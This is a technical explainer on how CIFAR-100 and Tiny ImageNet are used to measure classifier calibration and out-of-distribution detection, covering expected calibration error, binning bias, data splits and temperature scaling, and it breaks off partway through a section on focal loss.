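# CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as tests of calibration and out-of-distribution detection

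## The two datasets and the two tests

CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are collections of small labelled photographs. Machine learning researchers use them to train and test image classifiers, programs that assign each picture one name from a fixed list. The usual score is accuracy, the share of pictures that get the right name. Researchers also use both collections to test whether the probability that comes with each answer is reliable, which accuracy does not measure.

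CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, including camel, cattle, elephant and kangaroo, but not giraffe. Given a photograph of a camel, a classifier trained on these classes might output "camel" with a probability of 80%. The classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy, which means that about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with 80% probability are correct.

The same classifier cannot correctly label a photograph of a giraffe, because giraffe is not one of its classes. The most useful output would be some sign that the image is unfamiliar. Researchers call the task of recognizing such images out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and they call images from the same source and classes as the training images in-distribution (ID). A blurred camel would not normally count as OOD, because only its appearance has changed (a covariate shift), whereas the giraffe belongs to a new class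 (a semantic shift).

Success at one task does not guarantee success at the other. A classifier could have excellent calibration on camels and still label every giraffe a camel with 95% confidence. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a shared code base and set of benchmarks for OOD detection, describes an ideal classifier as one that can tell whether an image's class is on the list and, if so, name the class correctly. In practice, a detector added to the classifier scores each image for unfamiliarity and flags those that score above a threshold.

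### From logits to confidence

Calibration tests and many OOD detectors start from a neural network's logits, the raw scores it gives to each class. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) divides the network into an encoder, which turns the image into a vector of features, and a linear classifier, which turns that vector into logits. A CIFAR-100 network produces 100 logits for every image. A logit can be any number, including a negative one, so it is not yet a probability.

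The softmax function does the conversion. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them. For a network with 100 classes and logits z₁ to z₁₀₀, the probability of class k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀₀)).

Suppose a network has only three classes, and its logits are 4 for camel, 2 for cattle and 1 for kangaroo. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The network predicts camel, and its confidence, the probability of the class it predicts, is 84%.

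Adding ten to all three logits would change neither the prediction nor the confidence, because only the gaps between the logits matter. Doubling the logits widens those gaps and raises the confidence in camel from 84% to 98%, but camel remains the prediction. Two networks can therefore make the same prediction for every image, and so have the same accuracy, while one is far more confident than the other. This is why calibration has to be tested separately from accuracy.

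The formula also shows why the giraffe is a problem. Softmax probabilities always add up to 100% over the classes on the list, with no share for "none of these". A CIFAR-100 network must therefore divide a giraffe's 100% among camel, cattle and 98 other wrong answers. It could in principle spread this evenly, at 1% each, and the low confidence would be a good warning. But ordinary training only rewards the network for getting familiar images right and does nothing to make it spread probability evenly on unfamiliar ones. Park and colleagues note that modern networks often give wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs with far too much confidence.

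These numbers mean little on images the network was trained on, since a large network can nearly memorise them. So researchers divide a dataset into splits. The training images are used to set the network's weights. The validation images are used to make training choices, such as when to stop or which of several settings to keep. The test images should be used only at the end, to produce the reported score. Choosing settings by their test score makes that score too good, and Zhang and colleagues list several earlier detection papers that tuned their methods on test samples in this way.

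### CIFAR-100

The photographs in CIFAR-100 come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a much larger collection that groups at MIT and New York University gathered from the web. *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) describes how they searched for every non-abstract English noun in WordNet, a lexical database, and kept roughly the first 3,000 results for each. They shrank the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels and removed mostly white images and perfect duplicates, but not near-copies. Each picture kept its search term as a rough label, and Krizhevsky found these labels extremely unreliable.

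Alex Krizhevsky wanted to know whether a network could learn useful features from millions of unlabelled pictures. To test whether those features helped it recognise objects, he needed some pictures with reliable labels. He, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton labelled two subsets of the pictures and named them after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. CIFAR-10 has 6,000 images in each of 10 classes, and CIFAR-100 has 600 in each of 100 classes. Both were originally meant for measuring recognition.

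Each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images and 100 test images, for totals of 50,000 and 10,000. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists the classes in 20 "superclasses" of five. The trees are maple, oak, palm, pine and willow, and the aquatic mammals are beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale. Every image has a "fine" label for its class and a "coarse" label for its superclass. The grouping is informal (Krizhevsky acknowledges that mushrooms aren't really fruit or vegetables), but it puts classes that look alike together. Images are only 32 by 32 pixels, which leaves little detail for distinguishing similar classes such as maple and oak.

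CIFAR-100 has no official validation split, so research groups have to make their own. Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the 10,000 test images for validation and test on the other 9,000. Researchers can instead take the validation images from the training set, but the network then learns from slightly fewer images.

In 2020 MIT withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-100 was drawn from, because it contained offensive images and used derogatory terms as categories, and urged researchers to delete their copies (The Next Web, 2020). CIFAR-100, which has its own labels, stayed in circulation.

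### Tiny ImageNet

Tiny ImageNet began as a final project option in Stanford's computer vision class, CS231n. The class encouraged students to come up with their own projects, and its *Course Project* page offered the Tiny ImageNet Challenge to those who couldn't. Students trained a classifier, submitted its predictions for the test images to a course server and received a place on the class leaderboard. Boin's *Tiny ImageNet Challenge* reported a test accuracy of 44.0% with a fairly shallow network and modest hardware, enough for fifth place at the time.

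Tiny ImageNet's pictures come from ImageNet, a far larger collection whose standard 2012 competition version has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training photographs. The course staff took 200 of those classes and shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels. Each class has 500 training images, 50 validation images and 50 test images, according to notebook.community's copy of a course exercise, *TinyImageNet and Ensembles*. The totals are 100,000 images for training and 10,000 each for validation and test. A Tiny ImageNet picture has four times as many pixels as a CIFAR-100 picture but is still much smaller than the original photographs.

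Stanford withheld the test labels, as one would for a competition, and never released them. The copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, offers only the training and validation splits, and its *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet* gives −1 as the label for every test image. Nobody can compute test accuracy without the labels, so papers report Tiny ImageNet results on the 10,000 validation images.

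Reporting Tiny ImageNet scores on the official validation images is workable, but because of the name, a researcher may also use those images to choose settings, which in effect means tuning on the test set. The safe procedure is to hold out some of the 100,000 training images for choosing settings and use the official validation images only for the final score. A Tiny ImageNet score is hard to judge unless the paper explains which images were used to choose settings.

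### Why researchers chose these two

Researchers use these datasets in large part because training on them takes relatively little computation. Zhang and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 24 GB of memory, and their ImageNet networks on two. One pass through Tiny ImageNet's training images involves eight times as many pixels as a pass through CIFAR-100's. A pass through full ImageNet, at the usual input size of 224 by 224, involves roughly 150 times as many as Tiny ImageNet. Both small datasets are also easy to store. CIFAR-100 is a 161 MB download, and Tiny ImageNet takes up about 490 MB of disk space.

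Low training compute matters because researchers need to repeat each training run. Training starts from random weights and uses the images in random order, so the same recipe produces a slightly different network each time. Over three runs of ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 0.30 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.10 on CIFAR-100. A half-point gain on CIFAR-10 in a single run is therefore weak evidence that a new method is better.

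Their benchmark covers about 40 methods, and on the CIFAR datasets they ran three independent training runs for each. On full ImageNet they did not repeat the training. They used ready-made networks where they could, fine-tuned others for 30 epochs (passes through the training images), and left out three methods that needed more computing power than they had. Small images make repeated training practical for a university group, which can train a baseline and its own method several times and check whether the difference between them holds across runs.

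Another advantage of both datasets is their number of classes. CIFAR-10 is even easier to work with, but its ten classes, such as airplane, frog and ship, are mostly easy to tell apart. With 100 or 200 classes, many of them closely related, a network will more often have two or three plausible answers for an image, so its confidence matters more. The drawback is that each class has fewer images. If a network gets 77% of a class right, an estimate from CIFAR-100's 100 test images per class has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and one from Tiny ImageNet's 50 validation images per class has a standard error of about 6. Both datasets are therefore better for measuring performance across all classes than on any single class.

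And then there are the mistakes, which these datasets supply in quantity. Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 is right on 95.06% of CIFAR-10 images and 77.25% of CIFAR-100 images. Out of 10,000 images, that means:

- CIFAR-10: 10,000 × 0.0494 = 494 errors
- CIFAR-100: 10,000 × 0.2275 = 2,275 errors

(The actual test sets had 9,000 images, so the real counts were nearer 445 and 2,048.)

A calibration study needs those errors, because checking whether predictions made at 90% confidence fail one time in ten requires counting failures. If a researcher sorts the predictions into ten groups by confidence, CIFAR-10 provides an average of 49 errors per group and CIFAR-100 provides 228, so random variation affects the CIFAR-100 results much less.

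Lower accuracy also makes greater overconfidence possible. A network with ResNet-18's accuracy that put 100% confidence in every answer would overstate its accuracy by 4.94 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 22.75 on CIFAR-100. A method that corrects overconfidence would have over four times as much to correct on CIFAR-100, so its effect should be easier to see in a measure such as expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Tiny ImageNet is harder still. Boin's 44.0% accuracy corresponds to 5,600 errors in 10,000, and later networks have done better but still make many errors. Some of these errors are due to wrong labels in the data rather than mistakes by the network.

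Hard familiar images also make OOD detection more difficult. A network trained on otters may well give low confidence to a murky photograph of one, but low confidence is also the desired response to a giraffe, if the network wasn't trained on giraffes. If all the familiar images were easy, a simple rule such as "flag anything below 50% confidence" would be much less likely to raise false alarms.

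Zhang and colleagues write that larger datasets such as ImageNet "obviously carry greater importance", but they kept the CIFAR benchmarks. They also added ImageNet-200, a separate selection of 200 ImageNet classes, to get closer to ImageNet's scale with less computation. Park and colleagues (2026) also use CIFAR-100 alongside ImageNet. They train ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, average the results over three runs and use Tiny ImageNet as a source of unfamiliar images. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet count as unfamiliar to a network trained on CIFAR-10, so a CIFAR-100 image can be used to test detection in that network as well as calibration in a network trained on CIFAR-100.

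## Measuring calibration with ten thousand test images

Studies of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet usually compute their scores from 10,000 images. This is plenty for measuring accuracy, since an accuracy of 77% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. Measuring calibration requires more data because researchers have to group the images by confidence and estimate the accuracy of each group separately.

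### Three definitions of calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Here Y is the true class, Ŷ is the predicted class, P̂ is the confidence, and the vertical bar means "given that". This is the condition from the camel example in symbols. It is called top-label calibration, and it concerns only one of the 100 probabilities that a CIFAR-100 network gives each image.

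Class-wise calibration requires P(Y = k | P̂ₖ = p) = p for each of the 100 classes k, where P̂ₖ is the probability the network gives class k. Of all the images given a 10% probability of "camel", 10% should be camels, even though the network will have predicted another class for nearly all of them. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) motivates this with the example of a medical system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. The doctor needs the 10% to be right, but top-label calibration does not guarantee that it is.

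A network can have top-label calibration without class-wise calibration. Suppose it labels equal numbers of images camel and cattle at 80% confidence, and is right on 90% of those it labels camel and 70% of those it labels cattle. Its accuracy across both groups is 80%, matching its confidence, but it is underconfident about camels and overconfident about cattle.

Joint calibration is stricter still, and applies to the whole vector of probabilities. Among the images that get exactly 70% camel, 20% cattle and 10% kangaroo, the three animals should appear in those proportions. A network can meet both of the weaker conditions and fail this one. But with 100 classes, practically no two test images get the same vector, so there is no group of images in which to check the proportions. Kumar and colleagues note that most calibration papers concentrate on the top label.

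### Expected calibration error

Even top-label calibration is impossible to check exactly, since confidence varies continuously and few images share exactly the same value. Researchers therefore sort the images into bins of similar confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence across the bins, weighted by the number of images in each:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

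Bₘ is the set of images in bin m, |Bₘ| is the number of images in that bin, and n is the total number of images. Guo and colleagues, like many later papers, use 15 bins of equal width, so the top bin runs from about 93% to 100%. The example below uses only three bins.

| Images | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weight | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
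| 3,000 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.3 | 0.039 |
| 2,000 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.010 |

The last column adds up to 0.074, an ECE of 7.4%. The network's stated confidence implies 8,000 correct answers, but it classified 7,260 images correctly, 740 fewer.

In this example every bin is overconfident. If the last bin had a mean confidence of 0.40 and an accuracy of 0.45, the ECE would still be 7.4%, although the network would be underconfident on its hardest images. A reliability diagram shows the direction of the error by plotting the accuracy of each bin against its confidence. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. The diagram doesn't show how many images each bin holds, so a large gap may come from just a few images. Maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin (13 points here), has the same weakness.

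### A useless classifier with an ECE of zero

A classifier that is right on 77% of images and gives every prediction a confidence of 77% has an ECE of zero, because all its images fall into one bin and the gap in that bin is zero. Yet its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, because it is the same for both. Its AUROC, the ranking score that detection studies use, would be at chance. Kumar and colleagues give the simplest case, a classifier that outputs 50% for every picture in a collection that is half dogs and half cats.

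Two other scores do penalise this. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probabilities and what turned out to be true:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²

where pᵢₖ is the probability that image i gets for class k, and yᵢₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) uses only the probability of the true class:

NLL = −(1/n) Σᵢ log(probability of image i's true class)

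An image adds 4.6 to the NLL sum if the model gave its true class a probability of 1%, and 9.2 if the model gave it 0.01%. This contribution has no upper limit, so a few very confident mistakes can dominate the NLL, whereas the Brier score of a single image is at most 2.

The table below compares three invented classifiers. To keep the arithmetic short, it scores only whether the top answer is right. Both formulas therefore take their two-class forms, and the squared difference counts once per image.

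| Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% on every image | 77% | 0 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 95% on seven images in ten, 35% on the rest, and right that often | 77% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 100% on every image | 95% | 5% | 0.05 | infinite |

The top two classifiers have the same accuracy and ECE, but the one that separates easy images from hard ones has a much better Brier score (0.10 versus 0.18) and a much better NLL. Kumar and colleagues explain that the Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a "sharpness" term. The calibration error is zero for both classifiers, so the whole difference in their Brier scores comes from sharpness.

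The bottom row shows why neither score can replace ECE. That classifier is overconfident, but it makes so few mistakes that its Brier score is the best of the three. A better Brier score may mean better calibration or just higher accuracy. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) note in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that networks trained to minimise such scores are often miscalibrated, even though both scores are, in expectation, best when the stated probabilities equal the true ones. A paper that reports ECE alongside accuracy and one of these scores helps readers tell whether a better score reflects calibration or accuracy.

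### Why a perfect network does not score zero

Suppose a network has perfect top-label calibration, and a researcher sorts 10,000 test images into 15 bins of about 667 each. In a bin where the confidence is 90%, each image counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, which gives a standard deviation per image of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. The accuracy of 667 such images has a standard error of

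0.3 / √667 = 0.0116, or 1.16 percentage points.

So the bin's measured accuracy will usually be a point or so above or below 90% by chance. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so a chance excess in one bin can't cancel a shortfall in another. The average absolute size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.93 points for this bin. If the per-image standard deviation of 0.3 is typical of all 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated network would get an ECE of about 0.9%.

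This floor grows with the square root of the number of bins and shrinks with the square root of the number of images. It is 1.3 points with 5,000 images and 2.4 points with 10,000 images in 100 bins.

The bias matters most for networks that are already well calibrated. If a bin has a true gap of 5 points, a chance error of 1.16 points will almost never change the gap's sign, and the errors average out over many test sets. But if the true gap is zero, an error in either direction adds to the ECE. An uncorrected CIFAR-100 network with an ECE in double figures is clearly overconfident, but when one method gets 1.2% and another gets 0.9%, the test set may be too small to show which is better calibrated.

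Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias by simulation. They took the outputs of ten trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and fitted one curve to the spread of confidence and another to the relation between confidence and accuracy. From the curves they could compute the true calibration error. They then drew 1,000 artificial test sets from the same curves, measured the error on each, and compared the average with the truth. The bias increased as the true error fell, as the arithmetic above would suggest. (They squared the gaps instead of taking absolute values, so the sizes they found do not carry over exactly to ordinary ECE.)

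Binning can also make calibration error look smaller than it is. In a bin that runs from 87% to 93%, overconfidence at one end can cancel underconfidence at the other. Kumar and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, the binned error never exceeds the true error, and they construct a case where the binned error is zero while the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also tested a recalibrated ImageNet network on 25,000 images. Its calibration error appeared to be about 2% with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. They conclude that earlier papers had reported errors that were too low. But finer bins also give noisier estimates, so some of the rise may be noise.

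Using more bins hides less error but adds noise, so a researcher has to balance the two. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins increases with the size of the test set and also depends on the network, so no single number is right for every paper.

### Better bins, and estimators without bins

Equal-width bins are the usual choice, but they work poorly for neural networks. Most confidences are close to 100%, so most images fall into the top bin and some of the other bins hold very few. Nixon and colleagues write that one or two bins typically determine most of the ECE.

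The alternative is equal-mass bins, which all hold the same number of images and so are narrow where many images have similar confidence. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, equal-mass bins had consistently less bias than equal-width bins, most clearly on the CIFAR datasets, where confidence is most skewed. Nixon and colleagues varied the number of bins from 10 to 50 and found that equal-mass measures ranked recalibration methods much more consistently. Switching takes almost no effort, and the evidence for it is about as strong as any in this area.

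A further improvement is to subtract the expected noise. Weather forecasters worked out a debiased estimator that replaces the squared gap in each bin with

(acc − conf)² − acc × (1 − acc) / (n_b − 1)

where n_b is the number of images in the bin. For 667 images at 90% accuracy, the subtracted term is 0.09 / 666 = 0.000135, the square of the 1.16-point standard error worked out earlier. On a perfectly calibrated network the two terms cancel on average. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of images needed for a good estimate then grows with the square root of the number of bins, instead of in proportion to it. The proof covers squared gaps. For ordinary ECE they offer a similar correction that works well in their experiments but has no guarantee.

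Roelofs and colleagues propose another estimator, ECE-sweep, which chooses the number of bins automatically. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. It stops when a more confident bin is less accurate than the one below it, which the researchers treat as a sign of noise. On simulated versions of real networks, its average bias was about 30% lower than the debiased estimator's, but the debiased estimator did better on perfectly calibrated networks.

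The choice of estimator can change a practical decision. Roelofs and colleagues used their own fitted curves to determine which of three recalibration methods was best for each of ten networks. Choosing by standard ECE gave the same answer for three networks, and choosing by ECE-sweep did so for seven. However, all the fitted curves have accuracy rising with confidence, which ECE-sweep also assumes, so the comparison may favour it. Ten networks is also a small sample.

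Calibration can also be measured without bins. A kernel density estimator works out the accuracy at, say, 90% confidence from all the images, with the most weight on those closest to 90%. This gives a smooth curve, but the researcher has to choose a width, which sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance, and that choice creates the same trade-off as the number of bins. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, one such estimator had the lowest bias on perfectly calibrated networks and by far the highest on realistic ones. They blame the rule for setting the width, which its designers had tried on artificial data with a quite different spread of confidence. A measure based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test avoids the choice of width by taking the largest difference between the cumulative distributions of confidence and accuracy. Its values aren't interchangeable with ECE, which is an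 average rather than a worst case.

### Calibration class by class

To measure class-wise calibration, a researcher treats each class in turn as a yes-or-no question ("is this a camel?"), bins the probabilities for that class, and averages over the K classes:

class-wise ECE = (1/K) Σₖ Σ_b (n_bk / n) × |acc(b, k) − conf(b, k)|

Here n_bk is the number of images in bin b for class k, and acc(b, k) is the share of them that belong to the class. Nixon and colleagues call this static calibration error, or adaptive calibration error if the bins have equal mass. These definitions are still standard, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) gives both and credits them to the 2019 paper. Implementations don't always follow them, however. According to *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022), a widely used implementation of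 static calibration error pools the classes before comparing confidence with accuracy, so an error on camels can cancel an error on cattle.

Class-wise ECE looks small even for a badly calibrated network because the formula divides by the number of classes. The probabilities for one image can be wrong by at most 2 in total, which happens when the network gives 100% to a wrong class and 0% to the right one. Class-wise ECE therefore cannot exceed 2% on CIFAR-100 or 1% on Tiny ImageNet, so a class-wise ECE of 0.3% is not comparable to a top-label ECE of 0.3%.

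Most of the probabilities in the formula are also close to zero. A CIFAR-100 network gives "camel" a negligible probability on nearly all the 9,900 test images that aren't camels, and these values outweigh the informative ones. Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out probabilities below a threshold such as 1% or 0.1%.

What no formula can fix is the shortage of images, with only 100 per class for scoring on CIFAR-100 and 50 on Tiny ImageNet. Suppose a researcher computes a separate ECE for the images that the network labels camel, that there are about 100 of them, and that they go into five bins of 20. With the same standard deviation of 0.3 per image, a perfectly calibrated network would get

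0.8 × 0.3 / √20 = 0.054, or 5.4%.

For Tiny ImageNet, with 10 images per bin, it would get 7.6%. Averaging over all the classes makes the result vary less between test sets but doesn't remove the bias, because chance gaps count as positive in every class. Nixon and colleagues show that the calibration error of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 differs from class to class. With so few images, some of that variation would appear even if the network were equally well calibrated on every class.

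Still, class-wise measures can reveal errors that ECE misses. Nixon and colleagues tested histogram binning, a recalibration method that replaces each confidence with the measured accuracy of its bin. On CIFAR-10 it cut ECE from 2.4% to 0.7%, but the same error measured separately for each class fell only from 3.0% to 2.1%. The method had mainly corrected the average over all classes, which is what ECE measures. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so noise is a less likely explanation for the remaining class-wise error than it would be on CIFAR-100.

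### Testing whether a network is miscalibrated at all

Since a perfect network does not score zero, an ECE above zero proves nothing by itself. A statistical test asks how often a perfectly calibrated network would get an ECE as high as the observed one. One way to find out is to keep the network's confidences and invent the outcomes: count each prediction as right with a probability equal to its confidence, compute the ECE, and repeat many times. With 15 equal-mass bins, 10,000 images and a standard deviation of 0.3, these simulated scores would average 0.9% and exceed roughly 1.2% only one time in twenty. An observed ECE of 1.1% would then be consistent with perfect calibration. (The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, an older method from statistics, also asks whether predictions depart from perfect calibration by more than chance.)

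Passing such a test is weak evidence of good calibration if the test set is small. Roelofs and colleagues simulated networks with known amounts of miscalibration, allowed a 5% rate of false alarms, and counted how often the test missed a real problem. Detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 images, which is more than either dataset offers for scoring. With fewer than 500 images, the test reliably detected only errors above 10%. These thresholds are a rough guide because the simulations spread confidence evenly from 0 to 100%, whereas real networks' confidence values cluster near the top of that range.

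The measures also disagree, which makes methods harder to compare. Nixon and colleagues trained ten networks of the same design on each of several datasets and ranked them by many versions of calibration error. On CIFAR-10 the correlation between rankings averaged only about 0.5, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is none. Networks of the same design may differ little in calibration, which makes them hard to rank by any measure. Still, a new method that leads by a small margin on one measure may well not lead on another. Some papers therefore report several measures. *Calibrating a Deep Neural Network with Its Predecessors* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2023), for example, gives adaptive and class-wise versions of calibration error alongside ECE.

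### Which images to fit on, and which to score

Temperature scaling, the most common correction for overconfidence, divides all the logits by one number, the temperature. The temperature must be chosen using labelled images from outside the training set, which a large network has nearly memorised. These images must also be separate from the scored images, or the ECE would measure how well the temperature fits those particular images. Reusing the scored images would distort the ECE modestly for temperature scaling, which fits only one number, but could distort it severely for matrix scaling, a more flexible method that fits 10,100 numbers on CIFAR-100.

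A calibration study needs three sets of labelled images, and each of these datasets comes with only two. Guo and colleagues created a third for CIFAR-100 by holding out 5,000 of the 50,000 training images. Mukhoti and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, did the same. For Tiny ImageNet, they held out 50 training images per class to fit the temperature and used the official validation set as the test set. Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023), in *Calibration of Neural Networks*, split the official held-out set in half.

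| Study | CIFAR-100: train / fit / score | Tiny ImageNet: train / fit / score |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 45,000 / 5,000 / 10,000 | not used |
| Mukhoti and colleagues | 45,000 / 5,000 / 10,000 | 90,000 / 10,000 / 10,000 |
| Vasilev and D'yakonov | 50,000 / 5,000 / 5,000 | 100,000 / 5,000 / 5,000 |

The split that Mukhoti and colleagues used has become something of a convention. Tao and colleagues adopt it, and *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (2024) uses the same split sizes for both datasets. It removes a tenth of the training images but keeps all 10,000 held-out images for scoring. Splitting the held-out images instead leaves the training set whole but raises the noise floor from about 0.9 to 1.3 points. Scores from the two kinds of split aren't strictly comparable, because both the network and the noise differ. The convention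 seems the better choice for measuring small calibration errors.

Papers also differ in how they choose the temperature. Guo and colleagues pick the value with the lowest NLL on the validation images. Tao and colleagues and *Dual Focal Loss for Calibration* (2023) try values up to 10 in steps of 0.1 and keep the one with the lowest validation ECE. With 5,000 validation images, that means picking the lowest of about a hundred noisy ECE estimates. NLL has no bins and changes smoothly with temperature, so choosing by NLL should give a more stable result.

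It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Nixon and colleagues found that the temperature with the lowest calibration error was not the one with the lowest NLL, but Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, got very similar temperatures from the two criteria on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks. The choice of measure mattered more in another of Nixon and colleagues' experiments, on ImageNet, where they fitted temperatures to many calibration measures and scored them all by ECE. Temperatures fitted to measures that pool the classes, as ECE does, gave an average ECE of 2.1%, compared with 5.9% for those fitted to class-by-class measures. A method tuned on ECE therefore has an advantage when ECE is also the score, even with separate images for fitting and scoring.

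A single split also adds some random variation, because a different 5,000 validation images would give a slightly different temperature. Dabah and Tirer reduce this variation by repeating the split 100 times. Each time, they fit on a random tenth of the held-out set and score only images they didn't use for fitting. This averages out the variation in the temperature but not the variation from the choice of held-out set, because all 100 draws come from the same images.

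## What calibration experiments on the two datasets have found

A 2005 study found that neural networks usually gave reliable probabilities on two-class problems. In 2017, Guo and colleagues showed that this no longer held. On CIFAR-100, they compared LeNet, a five-layer network designed in 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy.

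They tested five networks on CIFAR-100 in all and corrected each one with temperature scaling.

| Network | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ResNet-110, skipping random layers in training | 12.67% | 0.96% |
| Wide ResNet-32 | 15.00% | 2.32% |
| DenseNet-40 | 10.37% | 1.18% |
| LeNet-5 | 4.85% | 2.02% |

A perfectly calibrated network would have an ECE of roughly 0.9% by chance on this many images, so by this measure three of the five were close to perfectly calibrated after scaling.

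To look for causes, Guo and colleagues varied one feature of the networks at a time. ResNets had higher ECE on CIFAR-100 when they were deeper or wider. A six-layer network had higher ECE with batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals between layers to make training more stable, than without it. ECE fell as they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights, even past the value that gave the best accuracy. They didn't claim to have proved that any of these features causes overconfidence.

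Their explanation starts from the training loss, which is the NLL (also called cross-entropy) of the training images. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident. In one CIFAR-100 run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test NLL was rising, which means the network was getting better at choosing classes but worse at estimating probabilities.

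Mukhoti and colleagues, in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, investigated the problem further with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. After epoch 150, the network's test NLL rose sharply. The whole rise came from misclassified images, on which the network was becoming increasingly confident. Cross-entropy reaches its minimum only when every training image gets a probability of 100% for its true class, which softmax can produce only if the logits are infinitely far apart, so the weights can keep growing for as long as training lasts.

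When Mukhoti and colleagues used early stopping, keeping the version of the network with the best validation ECE, calibration improved but test error rose significantly. Tao and colleagues found a possible reason in experiments on CIFAR-10, where different blocks of layers began to overfit at different times, so no single stopping point suited them all. They proposed combining parts of a network from different stages of training.

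### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a positive temperature T, so the softmax formula becomes

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

In the earlier example, the logits were 4 for camel, 2 for cattle and 1 for kangaroo, which gave probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. With T = 2, the logits become 2, 1 and 0.5. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65, which add up to 11.76, so the probabilities become 63%, 23% and 14%.

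Camel is still the prediction, as it would be for any positive T. Dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order, the exponential function preserves that order, and every class has the same denominator, so accuracy doesn't change. The ratio of camel's probability to cattle's is exp(2 / T), which is always greater than 1. As T grows, all three probabilities approach one third, and as T shrinks towards zero, camel's approaches 100%.

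Guo and colleagues were surprised that temperature scaling did so well with only one number. Vector scaling fits a separate multiplier for each class, but the multipliers came out nearly equal and the ECE was about the same (1.32% on ResNet-110). Matrix scaling, which fits 10,100 numbers, overfitted the 5,000 validation images and raised the same network's ECE to 25.49%. Fitting a temperature also takes only a fraction of a second.

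As a side effect, temperature scaling can change how images rank by confidence, even though it preserves the ranking of classes within each image. Suppose a CIFAR-100 network is 50% confident in its answer on two images. On the first, the remaining 50% goes to one other class, and on the second it is spread evenly over the other 99 classes. With T = 2, the confidence stays at 50% on the first image but falls to 9% on the second, because scaling raises every small probability relative to the large one.

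*Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (Joy, Pinto and colleagues, 2022) measured how temperature scaling affects a system that declines to answer when its confidence is low. The score summarises accuracy on the remaining images as the system rejects more and more. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the score slightly, from 93.96 to 93.62.

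Dabah and Tirer found a larger effect on conformal prediction, a family of methods that output a set of classes with a guaranteed chance of including the true one. For one such method at a 90% guarantee, temperature scaling a CIFAR-100 ResNet-50 made the guarantee hold more evenly across classes but increased the average set from 5.31 classes to 9.14. So a lower ECE doesn't make the probabilities better for every purpose.

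### Changing the loss

Other methods try to prevent overconfidence during training. Focal loss multiplies the usual loss by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the true class. If p is the probability of the true class, cross-entropy is −log(p), and focal loss is

−(1 − p)^γ × log(p)

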